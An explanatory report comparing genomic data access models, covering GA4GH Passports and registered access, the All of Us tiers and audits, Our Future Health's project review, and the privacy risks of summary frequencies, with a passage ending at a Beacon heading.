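ELIXIR, NIH and the US charity Autism Speaks had adopted Passports by 2021, according to Voisin and colleagues. ELIXIR had 32 services in production or testing that used access information from Passports. The European Genome-phenome Archive supported visas from 1,349 data access committees.

Neither number measures how much people used registered access. The archive's committees approve requests for controlled access, and we can't tell from their number how many researchers presented a visa. Voisin and colleagues do not divide ELIXIR's 32 services by tier or separate working services from tests. They describe ELIXIR as handling the two registered-access visas, but the uses they report at the other two organisations are for controlled access. Autism Speaks, for example, used Passports to control access to thousands of genomes from families affected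 by autism.

NIH has since made Passports a more routine part of controlled access. Its Researcher Auth Service signs users in to its controlled-access repositories after an approved provider has verified their identity. The repository or a data access committee still decides whether to approve their research. Terra, an online platform for analysing biomedical data, describes how it uses the service in *RAS Integration for AnVIL Data* (2026). Since 25 March 2026, researchers have had to link their Terra accounts to the service to use controlled datasets from AnVIL, a US genomic data resource. Terra then uses their Passport to work out which data they may open.

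NIH also developed its own type of visa, "NIH RAS Controlled Access", which combines many approvals from its dbGaP archive in one token. It is the only entry in GA4GH's registry of custom visas.

The Portuguese Beacon is a more relevant recent example because its design includes a registered tier. Oliveira and colleagues built it as part of the European Genomic Data Infrastructure project, which is setting up a network for finding and using genomic data across countries. The standard Beacon v2 software they started with had no access controls, so they added a sign-in system and Passport checks.

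The system gives confirmed researchers more access than people who have only logged in. A visitor who does not log in can query only public datasets. Someone with an ordinary login can also ask yes-or-no questions about registered and controlled datasets, subject to a cap meant to prevent re-identification. A confirmed researcher has full access to registered datasets but can ask only the capped questions about controlled ones, unless a committee has approved the researcher. The capped questions are supposed to help people find datasets worth applying for.

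Oliveira and colleagues tested the system on a synthetic dataset of 2,504 people, which they set to registered access for some tests. They had also added one real dataset, from a colorectal cancer study. The tests are good evidence that a Beacon can apply the registered tier, but they do not show that many researchers use it. Neither Oliveira and colleagues nor Voisin and colleagues report how many registered users there are or how often those users make queries.

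Most documented uses of Passports are for controlled access. This makes some sense, since archives already had committees approving access and needed a way to send their decisions to computing platforms. Registered access also requires data holders to agree that a researcher's role is enough to grant access. GA4GH still describes a move towards role-based access between institutions as one of the specification's aims.

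### What a signature can prove

A valid signature proves who issued a visa and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the visa's statement is true or that the issuer was careful. Voisin and colleagues acknowledge that a data holder cannot tell from the two standards alone which brokers and issuers to trust. The organisations involved would have to agree on additional requirements and on how to assess and certify one another.

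In practice, a data holder keeps a list of the brokers and visa issuers it trusts, and GA4GH's guidance shows a settings file that names them. A clearinghouse must ignore visas from organisations it has no basis to trust, though it may rely on another trusted service to make that judgment. The standards do not set a test for inclusion on the list.

Suppose a small clinic set up its own issuer and signed ResearcherStatus visas for all its staff, including the receptionist. The visas could be correctly formatted and validly signed. If the receptionist also accepted the terms, the only remaining protection would be the data holder's decision not to trust the clinic.

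NIH deals with this problem through contracts and a closed system. Its partners must check that NIH's own service issued each Passport, and they may not put NIH visas into a Passport from another broker. NIH also requires testing and continuing inspection of the partners' clearinghouses. This approach is easier for an organisation that controls access to the data and can exclude partners that do not comply.

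Registered access has to work with universities, hospitals and clinics in many countries, and Dyke and colleagues had already found it hard to agree on which of them to trust. A data holder might fully trust ELIXIR's broker but know very little about how a particular university decides who counts as faculty.

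## What do the All of Us tiers give researchers, and what do they ask in return?

The All of Us Research Program signs a contract with each university or hospital before its researchers can register, which gives the programme more leverage over those institutions than a GA4GH data holder has. The NIH funds the programme, which collects health records, DNA samples and survey answers from people across the United States and aims to enrol at least a million. By June 2026 more than 883,000 people had enrolled, and researchers could use data from over 747,000 of them, according to NIH (2026).

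The announcement also credits "nearly 23,000 researchers" with more than 1,400 publications. The 23,000 are probably registered users rather than authors, because *AoU RA Connections Winter 2026* (2026), a newsletter from programme partner RTI International, reported more than 21,500 people using the research platform a few months earlier. Use has grown quickly since August 2023, when 556 institutions had agreements and more than 5,000 approved researchers were working on over 4,400 projects, according to *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024).

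### The levels of data

The All of Us Research Program's *Glossary* (2026), updated in July, lists four tiers of participant data and a separate category of synthetic data.

| Level | What it holds | How the programme alters the data | What a user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Tier | Summary statistics only | Rounds counts and groups ages | No login |
| Registered Tier | Individual health records, surveys, physical measurements and data from wearable devices | Removes or generalises many details | An institutional agreement, identity check, training and signed code of conduct |
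| Controlled Tier | The same kinds of data in finer detail, plus genomes | Removes direct identifiers but alters much less of the rest | The same steps, an agreement that covers this tier, and further training |
| Controlled Tier Plus | More sensitive and detailed data for specialised projects | Not stated in the glossary | A further application |
| Synthetic data | Artificial records modelled on the real ones | Generates new records designed to carry an extremely low risk of re-identification | Separate credentials |

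The Public Tier is a website called the Data Browser, where anyone can look up how many participants have a condition or gave a particular survey answer. According to the programme's *Data Access Framework*, an older policy document that is still online, any count below 20 appears as 20, and larger counts are rounded up to the next multiple of 20, so 1,245 becomes 1,260.

The Registered Tier has a separate record for each participant. The programme chose what to alter in these records by studying how likely a combination of details, such as age, sex and state of residence, was to single out one person in the dataset. It removes all free text, causes of death, active military service and diagnoses that might be public knowledge. It also removes any location smaller than a state, except the site that supplied the health record, and leaves out everyone over 89.

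The programme moves all of a participant's dates back by the same random number of days, between 1 and 365. Suppose a woman starts a drug on 10 March and has a stroke on 24 March, and her shift is 100 days. Her record will show the drug on 30 November and the stroke on 14 December. A researcher studying side effects can still see the two-week gap, but one studying whether strokes are more common in cold weather cannot use these dates.

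The changes to personal characteristics may limit researchers more. NIH says that 86% of participants come from communities that medical research has historically under-represented, a broad group that includes women and older adults. But the Registered Tier combines the less common racial groups, removes subgroups such as Hmong and Filipino, and puts every sexual orientation other than straight into one category. Researchers who chose All of Us for its diversity may therefore be unable to identify the group they want to study in this tier's data.

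Individual genomes are in the Controlled Tier, not the Registered Tier. The release of 26 June 2026 has 535,662 genomes sequenced by the standard method of reading DNA in short pieces, according to the programme's *All of Us Genomics & Multi-omics Quality Report*. It also has 14,521 genomes read in longer pieces and 553,949 samples tested with genotyping arrays, a cheaper method that checks a fixed list of variants. The number of short-read genomes is more than double the 245,388 that Bick and colleagues described two years earlier.

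The Controlled Tier also restores much of what the Registered Tier removes. According to the programme's *Data Access Tiers*, it includes the real dates of events and demographic details that the lower tier suppresses. It also includes the oldest participants. The 2026 release added the programme's first clinical notes, covering more than 99,000 people, according to *Our Largest Genomic Dataset*. This seems to be a change of policy, since the programme's *Participant Privacy Protections* lists free text as suppressed in both tiers. The older framework had anticipated notes from which software had removed direct identifiers, and it acknowledged that they might still contain sensitive information.

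Much less is public about Controlled Tier Plus. According to the glossary, authorised users may request it for specialised projects, and access takes more steps than for the two main tiers. The glossary does not name the data types or describe the steps.

Synthetic data reproduce some of the statistical relationships in the real dataset without describing any participant. A researcher might use them to test software before running it on real records. Users may not download even the synthetic data. They also need separate credentials to use this data, because permission for one kind of All of Us data does not automatically cover the others.

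### How a researcher registers

A researcher's institution must first sign a Data Use and Registration Agreement (DURA). The researcher or a signing official requests one through an online form. The institution's officials then settle the contract with Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which operates the programme's data centre. The agreement is free, but the programme estimates in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that completing it takes between a week and a year, depending on the institution. An agreement can cover the Registered Tier alone or both main tiers, and some institutions require a separate agreement for each researcher.

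The institution also supplies a list of its email domains, which the programme uses to recognise affiliated researchers. Once the agreement is in place, the remaining steps are quick. The All of Us Research Program gives these estimates on its registration page:

1. Set up two-step login through Google: 5 to 10 minutes.
2. Verify identity through Login.gov or ID.me: 10 to 20 minutes.
3. Complete training in the responsible conduct of research: 30 to 90 minutes.
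4. Sign the Data User Code of Conduct: 5 to 10 minutes.

Together these steps take between 50 minutes and a little over two hours, but most people take longer to finish, presumably because they stop partway through. Bick and colleagues found a median of 28.6 hours between first registering and completing the requirements. The fastest tenth finished within 48 minutes, and the slowest tenth took about 15 days or more.

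The 2018 GA4GH proposal lacked this kind of measurement, but the measurement covers only researchers whose institutions had already signed a DURA. Bick and colleagues contrast it with the "weeks to months" that a committee application can take, but a researcher whose university needs nine months to sign a DURA would be no better off. The university's later applicants would benefit, because they could register without waiting for another contract.

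The programme checks identity more strictly than the GA4GH model does. It uses Login.gov, a US government sign-in service, and ID.me, a private equivalent, which both ask for official photo identification. Nova Southeastern University's *All of Us Research Program Complete Guide* (2026) warns that the online check may take several attempts and says that researchers can complete it at a post office instead.

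On the other hand, the programme seems to require less proof of a person's role. Applicants at Nova Southeastern choose their role from a menu that includes "Student Researcher", and nobody at the university has to approve their access to the Registered Tier. The doctoral student who needed her supervisor to vouch for her at ELIXIR could register here in an afternoon if her university had signed. An administrator with a university email address could perhaps do the same. The programme knows who its users are but relies on their institutions to notice if one of them is not a researcher.

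To help with this, the programme sends a contact at the institution a monthly list of the institution's current users, with their tiers and details of the projects they have created. The contact can ask the programme to remove anyone who should not be on the list.

The monthly list also helps when people leave. According to the Nova Southeastern guide, each user logs in with a dedicated account ending in "researchallofus.org", separate from their university account. Closing a departing researcher's university email would therefore not by itself close the Workbench account. A contact who read the next list carefully could notice that the researcher was still registered within about a month, whereas ELIXIR might not notice until a 12-month confirmation expired. If nobody read the list, the researcher could remain registered until the annual renewal, when users must sign the code again and may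 have to repeat the training.

### What the Controlled Tier adds to registration

To access genomes, a researcher must belong to an institution whose DURA covers the Controlled Tier and complete a second training course, which takes about an hour by the Nova Southeastern guide's estimate.

Institutions can add their own conditions. At Nova Southeastern, the information security team must approve access, and the researcher's laboratory director or principal investigator must authorise it. The researcher must also promise to use only a particular university-issued computer. The guide connects these rules to the DURA and to a 2024 executive order that restricts access to genomic data by residents of certain countries. Another university might ask for much less, since the standard agreement for both tiers gives access to all of an institution's registered researchers.

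These are all checks on the person, the institution and the computer. Neither main tier requires a committee to approve a project before work begins. The programme calls this user-based approach a "data passport". One authorisation lets a researcher start any number of All of Us projects in the tiers they may use. The GA4GH Passport, by contrast, works across organisations.

The tier names can mislead, because the Controlled Tier is closer to GA4GH registered access than to controlled access as dbGaP practises it. The framework's summary of controlled data as needing "additional approval" may have added to the confusion, but the approval concerns who the user is.

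The programme can manage without project review partly because participants consent to general research use, with no restriction to particular diseases and no ban on commercial research. A data access committee would therefore have few limits to check a proposed study against. An archive of older collections, each with its own consent form, could not copy this arrangement so easily.

Researchers also do not need the programme's institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that oversees research on people, to review each project. The programme considers most of them not to be conducting human subjects research, because they work only with data from which it has removed identifying information. A researcher's own university may still require a local review.

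A separate board still reviews project proposals from outside sponsors who want to run studies with All of Us participants or use their stored blood and other samples. Review makes sense for samples because, unlike data, they can be used up.

### Working inside the Researcher Workbench

Under the GA4GH model, a data holder may let registered users download data. All of Us instead keeps participant-level records in the Researcher Workbench, a secure cloud platform where researchers select groups of participants and run analyses. Researchers can take out summary results but may not copy, download or screenshot individual records.

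The download ban makes it easier to justify offering genomes without project review. If the programme closes the account of a researcher who has obeyed the ban, that person loses access to the records as well as to future queries. For some time, the ban relied at least partly on researchers' compliance. Digital Health Insights reported that NIH agreed, after a federal audit, to add a technical or compensating control to prevent downloads of restricted data.

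The programme's *Code of Conduct* (2026) sets the rules for work on the platform. Much of it resembles the seven GA4GH statements, but All of Us is more specific about several risks:

- Users may not generate facial images, or anything comparable, that could help to identify a participant or their relatives.
- If they identify someone by accident, they must report it immediately and may not use the information or contact the person.
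- They may not link individual records to records from elsewhere without permission.
- They may not disclose individual records to anyone who is not an authorised user, even if the police or a court asks.

The code also bars users from giving artificial intelligence tools access to the data if those tools could export individual records. Researchers may run such tools inside the Workbench if they meet the programme's rules. Pasting a summary table into a public chatbot counts as disseminating the data, so the table must meet the same limits as a published one.

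Researchers can bring in their own data if they first remove anything that identifies people. This helps a team compare its patients with All of Us participants. But because of the limit on linking records, a researcher who knows that some of her patients are also in All of Us cannot simply match their records to get a fuller history.

The data are free, but each researcher pays Google Cloud for computing and storage after using up $300 in credits. A small survey analysis may never exceed the credits, though work on hundreds of thousands of genomes could cost far more.

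Bick and colleagues estimated that central storage and cloud tools would save funders $16.5 million a year compared with the usual practice of letting researchers download genomic data. They also estimated that one central copy costs about $1.14 million a year, while a copy at each of the 556 institutions would cost $1.16 billion. The $16.5 million estimate is more informative, because the $1.16 billion figure assumes that every institution would keep the entire dataset, which few would have reason to do.

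A central platform also makes every user dependent on its operator. The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world's largest genomics-and-health database* (2026) reported that the programme's budget was being cut by 72%. Scientists who have downloaded a dataset can keep working if its holder runs short of money, but Workbench users have no copy to fall back on.

The programme replaced its platform in 2026. Controlled Tier data from the previous release were available on the new version from 24 February, according to the notice *Release of Researcher Workbench 2.0 for CDRv8 Controlled Tier* (2026). Researchers keep the same login and face the same access requirements. The programme planned to end support for the old Workbench after the summer of 2026 and made the June data release available only on the new one. Under the code of conduct, users are to choose the latest data when they set up a workspace,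 so new projects should in effect begin on version 2.0.

### A public description of every project

Researchers create a separate workspace for each project and describe the project's purpose before they start. They state their scientific question, methods and expected findings in plain language, in up to 1,000 characters each. They also say whether they are studying groups historically under-represented in research and what they plan to do with data about American Indian and Alaska Native people.

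The programme publishes the description in an online directory, along with the researcher's name and affiliation. Dyke and colleagues considered something similar for GA4GH registered access and decided against it. All of Us had less choice, because the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires the government to publish who has access to the programme's sensitive data and for what purpose.

Researchers can begin work as soon as the workspace exists, but the code allows them to use it only for purposes that their description reflects. If a team registered a study of asthma and then started to examine the genetics of addiction in the same workspace, anyone reviewing the workspace would have a clear basis for a complaint.

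The programme allows exploratory research but asks researchers to describe each project specifically. A very broad description would give researchers more freedom, but participants would learn less from it.

### The Resource Access Board

The Resource Access Board (RAB) reviews projects after researchers have started them. Its members include experts in clinical research, bioethics and privacy, as well as participants. It carries out routine audits, and anyone who reads the public directory can ask it to examine a project.

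Reviewers look for breaches of the code and for research that could stigmatise a group. Researchers who are worried about a project of their own can request a review when they create the workspace. According to Nova Southeastern's guide, the RAB responds within five business days and work can continue in the meantime. If the board has serious concerns, it may ask the researcher to pause the project. It can also request changes, and for serious violations it can recommend that the programme end the project or disable the researcher's account.

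Under the code, the programme may also put the person's name and affiliation on a public list of violators, notify NIH or pursue financial or legal consequences. All of Us already has the user's verified name and a log of their work, whereas a GA4GH data holder may know a user only by a coded identifier. All of Us also controls the platform, so it can stop access without anyone else's cooperation.

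A researcher who disagrees with a decision can appeal twice, each time within 30 days. Under the programme's *Data User Appeals Policy*, a review team considers the first appeal, and the programme's chief executive or a delegate decides the second. Penalties stay in force during appeals, so a researcher whose account was wrongly disabled could lose weeks of working time before regaining access.

### The limit of 20

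Users may not publish or share statistics about fewer than 20 participants unless the programme's dissemination policy allows it or they obtain an exception. When a group is very small, a reader who knows something about one member could recognise that person in the results.

Suppose a researcher finds that 7 of 100 patients with a heart condition carry a particular variant. Under the programme's guidance, she should round that count up to 20, though she could report a count of 35 as it is. She must also make sure that readers can't work out the original count from the rest of her table. If it showed 100 patients in total and 93 without the variant, they could subtract to get 7.

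The limit matters most for rare variants, which are one of the main reasons to collect so many genomes. Among 535,662 people, a group of 20 is about one person in 27,000. A researcher who finds a rarer variant can study its carriers inside the Workbench but may need an exception to report their exact number. The RAB considers these requests, so a researcher may need a committee's permission to publish a result even though nobody had to approve the project.

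Researchers must tell the programme about a publication or presentation at least two weeks beforehand. The programme uses this notice to plan its communications, and researchers do not need its approval for the manuscript. If a researcher overlooked a small count in a table, the count could be published without anyone at All of Us having checked it.

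## What is gained and lost when no committee reviews the project?

The table compares who checks what under open access, GA4GH registered access, the two main All of Us tiers and dbGaP's controlled access. The dbGaP column draws mainly on *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* (Dahlquist, Nelson and Fullerton, 2023). Its review of 94 public documents about dbGaP and five newer NIH cloud platforms took place in summer 2021, so some details may have changed.

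| Check | Open access | GA4GH registered access | All of Us Registered Tier | All of Us Controlled Tier | dbGaP controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | None | University login, or contact details that someone can verify | Photo identification through Login.gov or ID.me | Photo identification through Login.gov or ID.me | NIH account, and the committee verifies the applicant |
| Role | None | An institution, colleague or clinical licence confirms it | User states it, and the institution gets a monthly list of its users | User states it, and the institution gets a monthly list of its users | Committee considers professional standing, often through publications |
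| Terms | Sometimes a licence | Seven standard statements | Code of conduct and one training course | Code of conduct and two training courses | Data use agreement |
| Institution | None | Confirms the role but signs no contract with the data holder | Signs a DURA | Signs a DURA that covers this tier | Signs the agreement with the investigator |
| Purpose | None | User promises to keep to permitted uses | User publishes a description, which a board may review later | User publishes a description, which a board may review later | Committee compares the plan with participants' consent before release |
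| Security | None | User promises to protect the data and delete old copies | User works on the programme's platform and may not remove individual records | User works on the programme's platform and may not remove individual records | User and institution must have a security plan and destroy local copies after use |

In the table, only dbGaP has someone who reads the research plan and can refuse it. A registry could supply most of the other facts, so supporters of registered access argue that much of a committee's work is confirming what someone else already knows. This is plausible, but the argument would be stronger with a record of how committees divide their time between checking the applicant and reviewing the plan.

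Of the five cloud platforms that Dahlquist and colleagues compared, only All of Us used no data access committees. The other four sent outside researchers' requests for controlled data to a committee. They host data from many separate studies whose participants agreed to different terms, so they still had reason to review projects even on a secure platform.

### Faster access

The best measurement of speed comes from Bick and colleagues, who found that All of Us researchers whose institutions had already signed an agreement took a median of 28.6 hours to get access. No committee has to act during that time, so the figure probably depends mostly on how soon researchers complete the training. Bick and colleagues also say that a committee application takes "weeks to months", but this is a general description, because they did not time researchers who applied for similar data that way.

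Two British programmes give a more definite baseline. Our Future Health checks researchers much as All of Us does, but then reviews each study. According to its *Apply to access the data*, researchers hear about their registration within two weeks and about their study within 60 days. That makes up to 74 days, plus the time to write the application. Genes & Health, a study of British Bangladeshi and Pakistani people, gives requests for data alone a lighter review and usually decides them at the next month's committee meeting, according to its *Apply for access*.

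The difference is larger for later projects. Suppose a researcher finishes a study of heart failure and wants to look at kidney disease. In All of Us, she can describe the new project and start the same day. At Our Future Health, she is still registered but must submit another study application or amend the old one, and an amendment can take up to 35 days.

Dropping project review therefore seems to save researchers weeks once their institution has signed an agreement. Access times don't show whether the saved weeks lead to more or better research.

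### Less work for data holders

Dyke and colleagues expected registered access to save data holders work, but did not measure the saving.

In August 2023 the All of Us programme had more than 4,400 active projects, or about eight for each institutional agreement. If a committee had spent one hour on each project, it would have needed about 4,400 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The programme may not have saved that much time, because some researchers would never have applied to a committee, and All of Us still has to negotiate contracts, verify identities, provide training and audit projects.

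Much of the work of running registered access grows with the number of institutions or users, while a committee's work grows with the number of projects. Registration should therefore save the most work when a dataset is popular and each user starts several projects. A small archive that receives ten requests a year might spend more on setting up a registration system than it spends on its committee.

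Committees would also keep some of their work, and Dyke and colleagues suggest that they could handle data breaches.

### Exploration and several datasets at once

Exploratory use should benefit most under the GA4GH model, because a registered user can query a dataset without saying why. The All of Us Research Program gives researchers less freedom, because its *Data User Code of Conduct* requires them to describe each project and take only the minimum data they need for their research objective. A researcher could describe a plan to scan thousands of traits for links to one gene, but would struggle to justify opening the data simply to look around.

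There is little evidence for this benefit beyond the argument for it. A Beacon operator could test it by counting how many registered users requested the underlying records after a query, and how many decided from the answer that applying was not worthwhile.

The benefit of using several datasets at once also remains unproven. Cabili and colleagues wanted one credential to open a growing body of data, but All of Us does not test this because its data passport covers only the programme's own resources. Even within those resources, users may not access more than one tier at the same time, and they need the Resource Access Board's permission to link individual records from separate datasets.

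Differences in login requirements between platforms are another obstacle. In 2021, Dahlquist and colleagues found that a researcher could enter the middle tier of Kids First, an NIH platform for childhood diseases, with a Facebook or LinkedIn account. At the time, the Registered Tier of All of Us required an account in NIH's grant system. A login that Kids First accepted would have given All of Us very little information about the user. Researchers will get one registration for many datasets only if the holders of those datasets first agree on what a researcher must prove to register.

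### Uses outside participants' consent

Suppose the participants in a dataset agreed only to research on diabetes, and a geneticist wants to use their data to study schizophrenia. At dbGaP, the committee would compare her plan with the consent limits and should reject it. Under GA4GH registered access, she has promised to respect the same limits, but nobody reviews her plan, so the data holder may never find out if she ignores them.

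Honest mistakes are probably more common. The geneticist might want to study a schizophrenia drug that can cause diabetes, and reasonably believe that this counts as diabetes research. A committee could tell her whether it does before she started, but under registered access she has to judge for herself or think to ask. Software that compares a stated purpose with coded consent limits might catch the obvious mismatch in the first case, but perhaps not this borderline one. GA4GH registration cannot currently use such software because it does not include a statement of purpose.

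All of Us largely avoids the problem because its participants agreed to general research use. Users may do only biomedical or health research and may not use the data for marketing, and these remaining limits are simple enough to put in a code of conduct.

This gives data holders a reason to favour collections with broad consent. Dahlquist and colleagues report that Kids First told contributors it would give lower priority to data whose participants had consented only to research on a particular disease. Such a policy simplifies access for researchers, but it could make it harder to include participants willing to share their data for only some purposes.

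### Research that stigmatises a group

A study can stay within participants' consent, identify nobody and still harm the people it describes. The All of Us Research Program's *Policy on Stigmatizing Research* covers any proposal, project or question that could promote "marginalization, discrimination, or loss of status" for a person or group. According to the policy, stigma develops when people label a difference, attach an undesirable trait to everyone with the label, and treat them as outsiders. The labeled group then loses status, and the effects are worse when the prejudiced people also hold power. Poor research can contribute by making the supposed link between the group and the trait look scientific.

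In the All of Us Research Program's *Research Roundup* (2023), Harvey Murff, a co-chair of the Resource Access Board, gives the example of a researcher who suspects that race affects people's willingness to get screened for a medical condition. The data may show a difference between racial groups, but the cause could be that some people live closer to a screening facility. If the researcher attributes the difference to attitude, health officials might pay for a campaign to persuade the less-screened group to get screened when it needs a nearby clinic.

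The programme's privacy rules could make this mistake harder to correct, because a researcher in the Registered Tier cannot see locations precise enough to measure how far each participant lives from a facility.

Registration cannot catch this kind of problem, because the researcher may be who she claims to be, hold a suitable post and sincerely accept every term. The harm can also reach members of the group who never joined the programme and so have no consent to withdraw.

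A committee that reads the plan could ask about distance before the work begins, but it could not prevent every stigmatising study. According to the All of Us policy, stigma can come from a study's design or from how people interpret its findings. A committee can challenge a biased question but cannot review findings that do not exist yet. The programme concedes that it is "likely impossible" to eliminate stigmatising research completely.

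The definition is also very broad. A study that finds a high rate of diabetes in a poor community could stigmatise the people who live there, but it may also help them get better care. A cautious committee could block research that the community wants. All of Us encourages researchers to talk directly with the communities they study, which seems likely to help with this judgement whether or not a committee makes it.

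### Our Future Health keeps the review

Our Future Health is a useful comparison because it has many of the same protections as All of Us and adds project review. It is the UK's largest health research programme and aims to recruit 5 million adults. *Cohort Profile* (Cook, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2.4 million people had consented by June 2025. Researchers analyse the data in a secure environment.

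To register with Our Future Health, a researcher must work for an eligible organisation or be a supervised student there, accept the programme's terms and prove that they have completed recent training in handling personal data. In a GA4GH system, this would be enough to get access to registered-access data, but at Our Future Health it only allows the researcher to apply.

The study application describes the research and the data it needs. An authorised representative of the researcher's organisation signs it and takes overall responsibility for the study. An Access Board of experts, members of the public and participants then reviews it. According to Our Future Health's *The Access Board*, the board approves only health-related research that fits participants' consent, serves the public good and matches the programme's objectives. All of Us checks the first two of these conditions only afterwards,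 if at all, and a GA4GH registry cannot check any of them.

If the board approves a study, Our Future Health publishes a plain-language summary. The researcher must report on the study every year and submit a form before publishing results.

The 60-day limit is long compared with the All of Us median, but the board's review also means that researchers don't have to apply separately for ethics review. A National Health Service (NHS) ethics committee has given an opinion that covers every approved study of the programme's de-identified data. Our Future Health's *Programme design and recruitment* explains that researchers need no ethics opinion of their own if they follow the programme's protocol and access process. All of Us doesn't require this step of most researchers either, but its reason is that their work is not human subjects research.

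The review may also help Our Future Health avoid suspicion of favouritism. Cook and colleagues describe the programme as a collaboration between the public sector, life sciences companies and charities. Participants might reasonably worry that a company that helped pay for the data would get special treatment, but Our Future Health says its board holds partners and outside researchers to the same standards. All of Us has a similar principle of equal access, but it has no independent decision on each project that participants could cite as evidence of fair treatment.

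Enrolment figures cannot show whether advance review makes people trust a programme more. Our Future Health has enrolled more participants than All of Us, but the two recruit in different countries with different health systems. Our Future Health's public register lists the studies that its board approved, so it does not show how much the board prevents. Judging the board's effect would also require knowing how many proposals it rejected and what changes it requested. Even a low rejection rate would not prove the review pointless, since researchers may drop or improve a weak proposal when they know that someone will read it.

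### Can a later audit replace advance review?

For some kinds of misuse, an audit works better than advance review. A committee sees what a researcher plans to do, but the researcher may later do something else. All of Us records what researchers do on its platform, so its staff can compare that activity with the published project description. At dbGaP, a researcher may have downloaded the data to a university computer, and Dahlquist and colleagues found that NIH reviewed possible incidents when notified. A researcher who switched from studying diabetes to studying schizophrenia would therefore be easier to detect on All of Us than at dbGaP, even though a committee had approved the dbGaP researcher's original plan.

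An audit is weaker when the research question itself is the problem, because a researcher may get an answer before anyone reviews the question. Even if she asks the All of Us board for a review, she can keep working during the five business days it has to respond, and a simple comparison between two groups might take an afternoon. If the board objects on the fifth day, it can stop the project and ask her not to publish, but she may already know the result and have told colleagues.

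Researchers also have to see the risk before they request a review. Murff says a main focus of the board's work is helping researchers who "may not have considered the implications of their research questions". These researchers are the least likely to ask for a review. A committee that read every plan would not depend on them to notice the problem.

Besides acting on requests from participants and the public, All of Us board members can find such projects by reading the descriptions themselves or using keyword searches. With thousands of projects in the directory, public scrutiny probably works best for topics that an organised group already watches. Keyword searches take little effort but are imprecise. A search for "race" would flag careful studies of unequal treatment along with careless ones, and could miss a stigmatising study that used neutral language.

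Some Indigenous people have questioned whether these arrangements protect their communities. In a discussion reported in Relias Media's *Indigenous People Grill NIH on All of Us Protections*, someone asked whether a tribal representative would sit on the board that decides what is stigmatising. NIH official Eric Dishman replied that the board would include American Indian and Alaska Native members. He also pointed to the public project descriptions and the board's power to stop a project. Communities can therefore object to a project, but only after they have found it.

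The programme has since said that it may audit research on these populations more often, which would put less of the burden on them. But if researchers expected more interruptions when they studied American Indian health, some might choose another subject, and a group that medical research has often neglected could receive even less attention.

How well audits work depends on how many projects the board examines and how soon it finds problems. The All of Us Research Program may publish a list of violators, but the list would not show how many projects the board had checked. Neither the code of conduct nor the programme's appeals policy sets a minimum number of audits or requires the programme to publish their results. Outsiders can judge the design of the audit system, but to judge its performance they would need figures such as the share of projects audited each year, the number of breaches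 and the typical delay before the board found one.

Under the basic GA4GH model, auditors would have much less to check later, because the data holder has no statement of purpose to compare with the user's queries. Replacing advance review with audit therefore requires at least a stated purpose, a record of the work and the power to stop it. All of Us has all three, none of which GA4GH registration requires.

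A data holder could also review only the projects that raise particular concerns. Genes & Health may send applications on sensitive subjects, such as mental health, to a Community Advisory Board after its executive committee has considered them. All of Us could similarly make researchers wait for its own board's answer when a project involves a sensitive topic or when they request a review themselves. If one in 20 of the 4,400 projects active in August 2023 had met that test, the board would have had about 220 to review. At the board's current speed, those researchers would wait about a week, while everyone else could still start immediately.

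## How well are participants protected when access rests on registration?

Three kinds of people could misuse participants' data under registered access, and the usual safeguards work differently against each. A curious user is a genuine researcher who looks up someone they know, perhaps a neighbour who has mentioned joining the study. A dishonest user intends to break the terms, for example by selling records. An outsider doesn't qualify for access but gets in with a colleague's account or a false affiliation.

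| Safeguard | Curious user | Dishonest user | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and role checks | Help the data holder trace them | Help the data holder trace and exclude them | Keep them out, unless they borrow an account or the check is weak |
| Terms of use | Tell them not to look people up | Give grounds for a penalty | Bind only the owner of the account |
| Data alteration | Makes a known person harder to recognise | Limits what copied records reveal | Limits what copied records reveal |
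| Secure workspace | Keeps a log of their searches | Makes copying harder, if someone checks what leaves | Makes copying harder, and lets the operator close the account |

GA4GH registration provides only two of the four safeguards (the identity and role checks, and the terms), while All of Us has all four. How much the two that registration lacks matter depends on what the data can reveal.

### What summary frequencies can reveal

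Data holders turned to sharing summary data about groups to reduce privacy risk, according to *Controlling the signal* (2017). An attack published in 2008 showed that this protection has limits.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to tell, for forensic purposes, whether a particular person's DNA was present in a sample from many people. They developed the theory, tested its limits in simulations and then tried it on real mixtures, where they could detect someone who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. A study's published frequencies resemble such a mixture, because they average the DNA of everyone who took part.

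The test compares the target with the study group and with a reference group from the general population. At each position in the genome, the attacker calculates:

*score = target's distance from the reference group − target's distance from the study group*

Suppose 30% of DNA copies in the population have the letter A at a given position, and a target has A on both copies. If the target joined a study of 1,000 people, their presence would raise the study's expected frequency from 30% to 30.07%. The target's distance from the reference group is 0.70 and from the study group 0.6993, so the score is 0.0007. A score this small at one position isn't evidence of membership, since chance alone could easily move the study's frequency by a whole percentage point. But chance raises the score at some positions and lowers it at others, while membership raises it slightly on average, so the effect of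 membership becomes detectable over hundreds of thousands of positions.

The attacker must already have the target's genetic data, and learns only whether the target took part. But if everyone in the study has schizophrenia, taking part reveals a diagnosis. According to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* (2009), the test might also show that a close relative of a participant was connected to the study.

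In *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (2009), Bruce Weir notes that the test is also sensitive to links between neighbouring variants. People tend to inherit these variants together, so they aren't independent evidence. Weir also points out that the target may belong to neither group. Someone whose ancestry is closer to the study group's could then look like a participant.

A positive result is also weaker evidence of membership when few of the people who might be members are. *A decade of research on genetic privacy* (Slobogin, Tellis and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect for summaries of participants' traits. For example, if 1,000 people from a city of a million joined a study, a test that wrongly flagged one non-member in 1,000 would flag about 1,000 non-members as well as the members, so only about half of its positive results would be correct. An attacker who already suspects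 that a particular person joined is in a much stronger position.

NIH changed its policy in August 2008, the month the attack was published, and both NIH and the Wellcome Trust restricted access to summary frequencies. The Wellcome Trust Case-Control Consortium responded by requiring registration, which Dyke and colleagues describe as limiting the data to consortium researchers.

Registration protected participants because fewer people had the table, and those who did knew that the consortium had their names. It did not change the frequencies, so a registered user could still download the table and run the test on their own computer, where the data holder could not see it.

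### Yes-or-no answers from a Beacon

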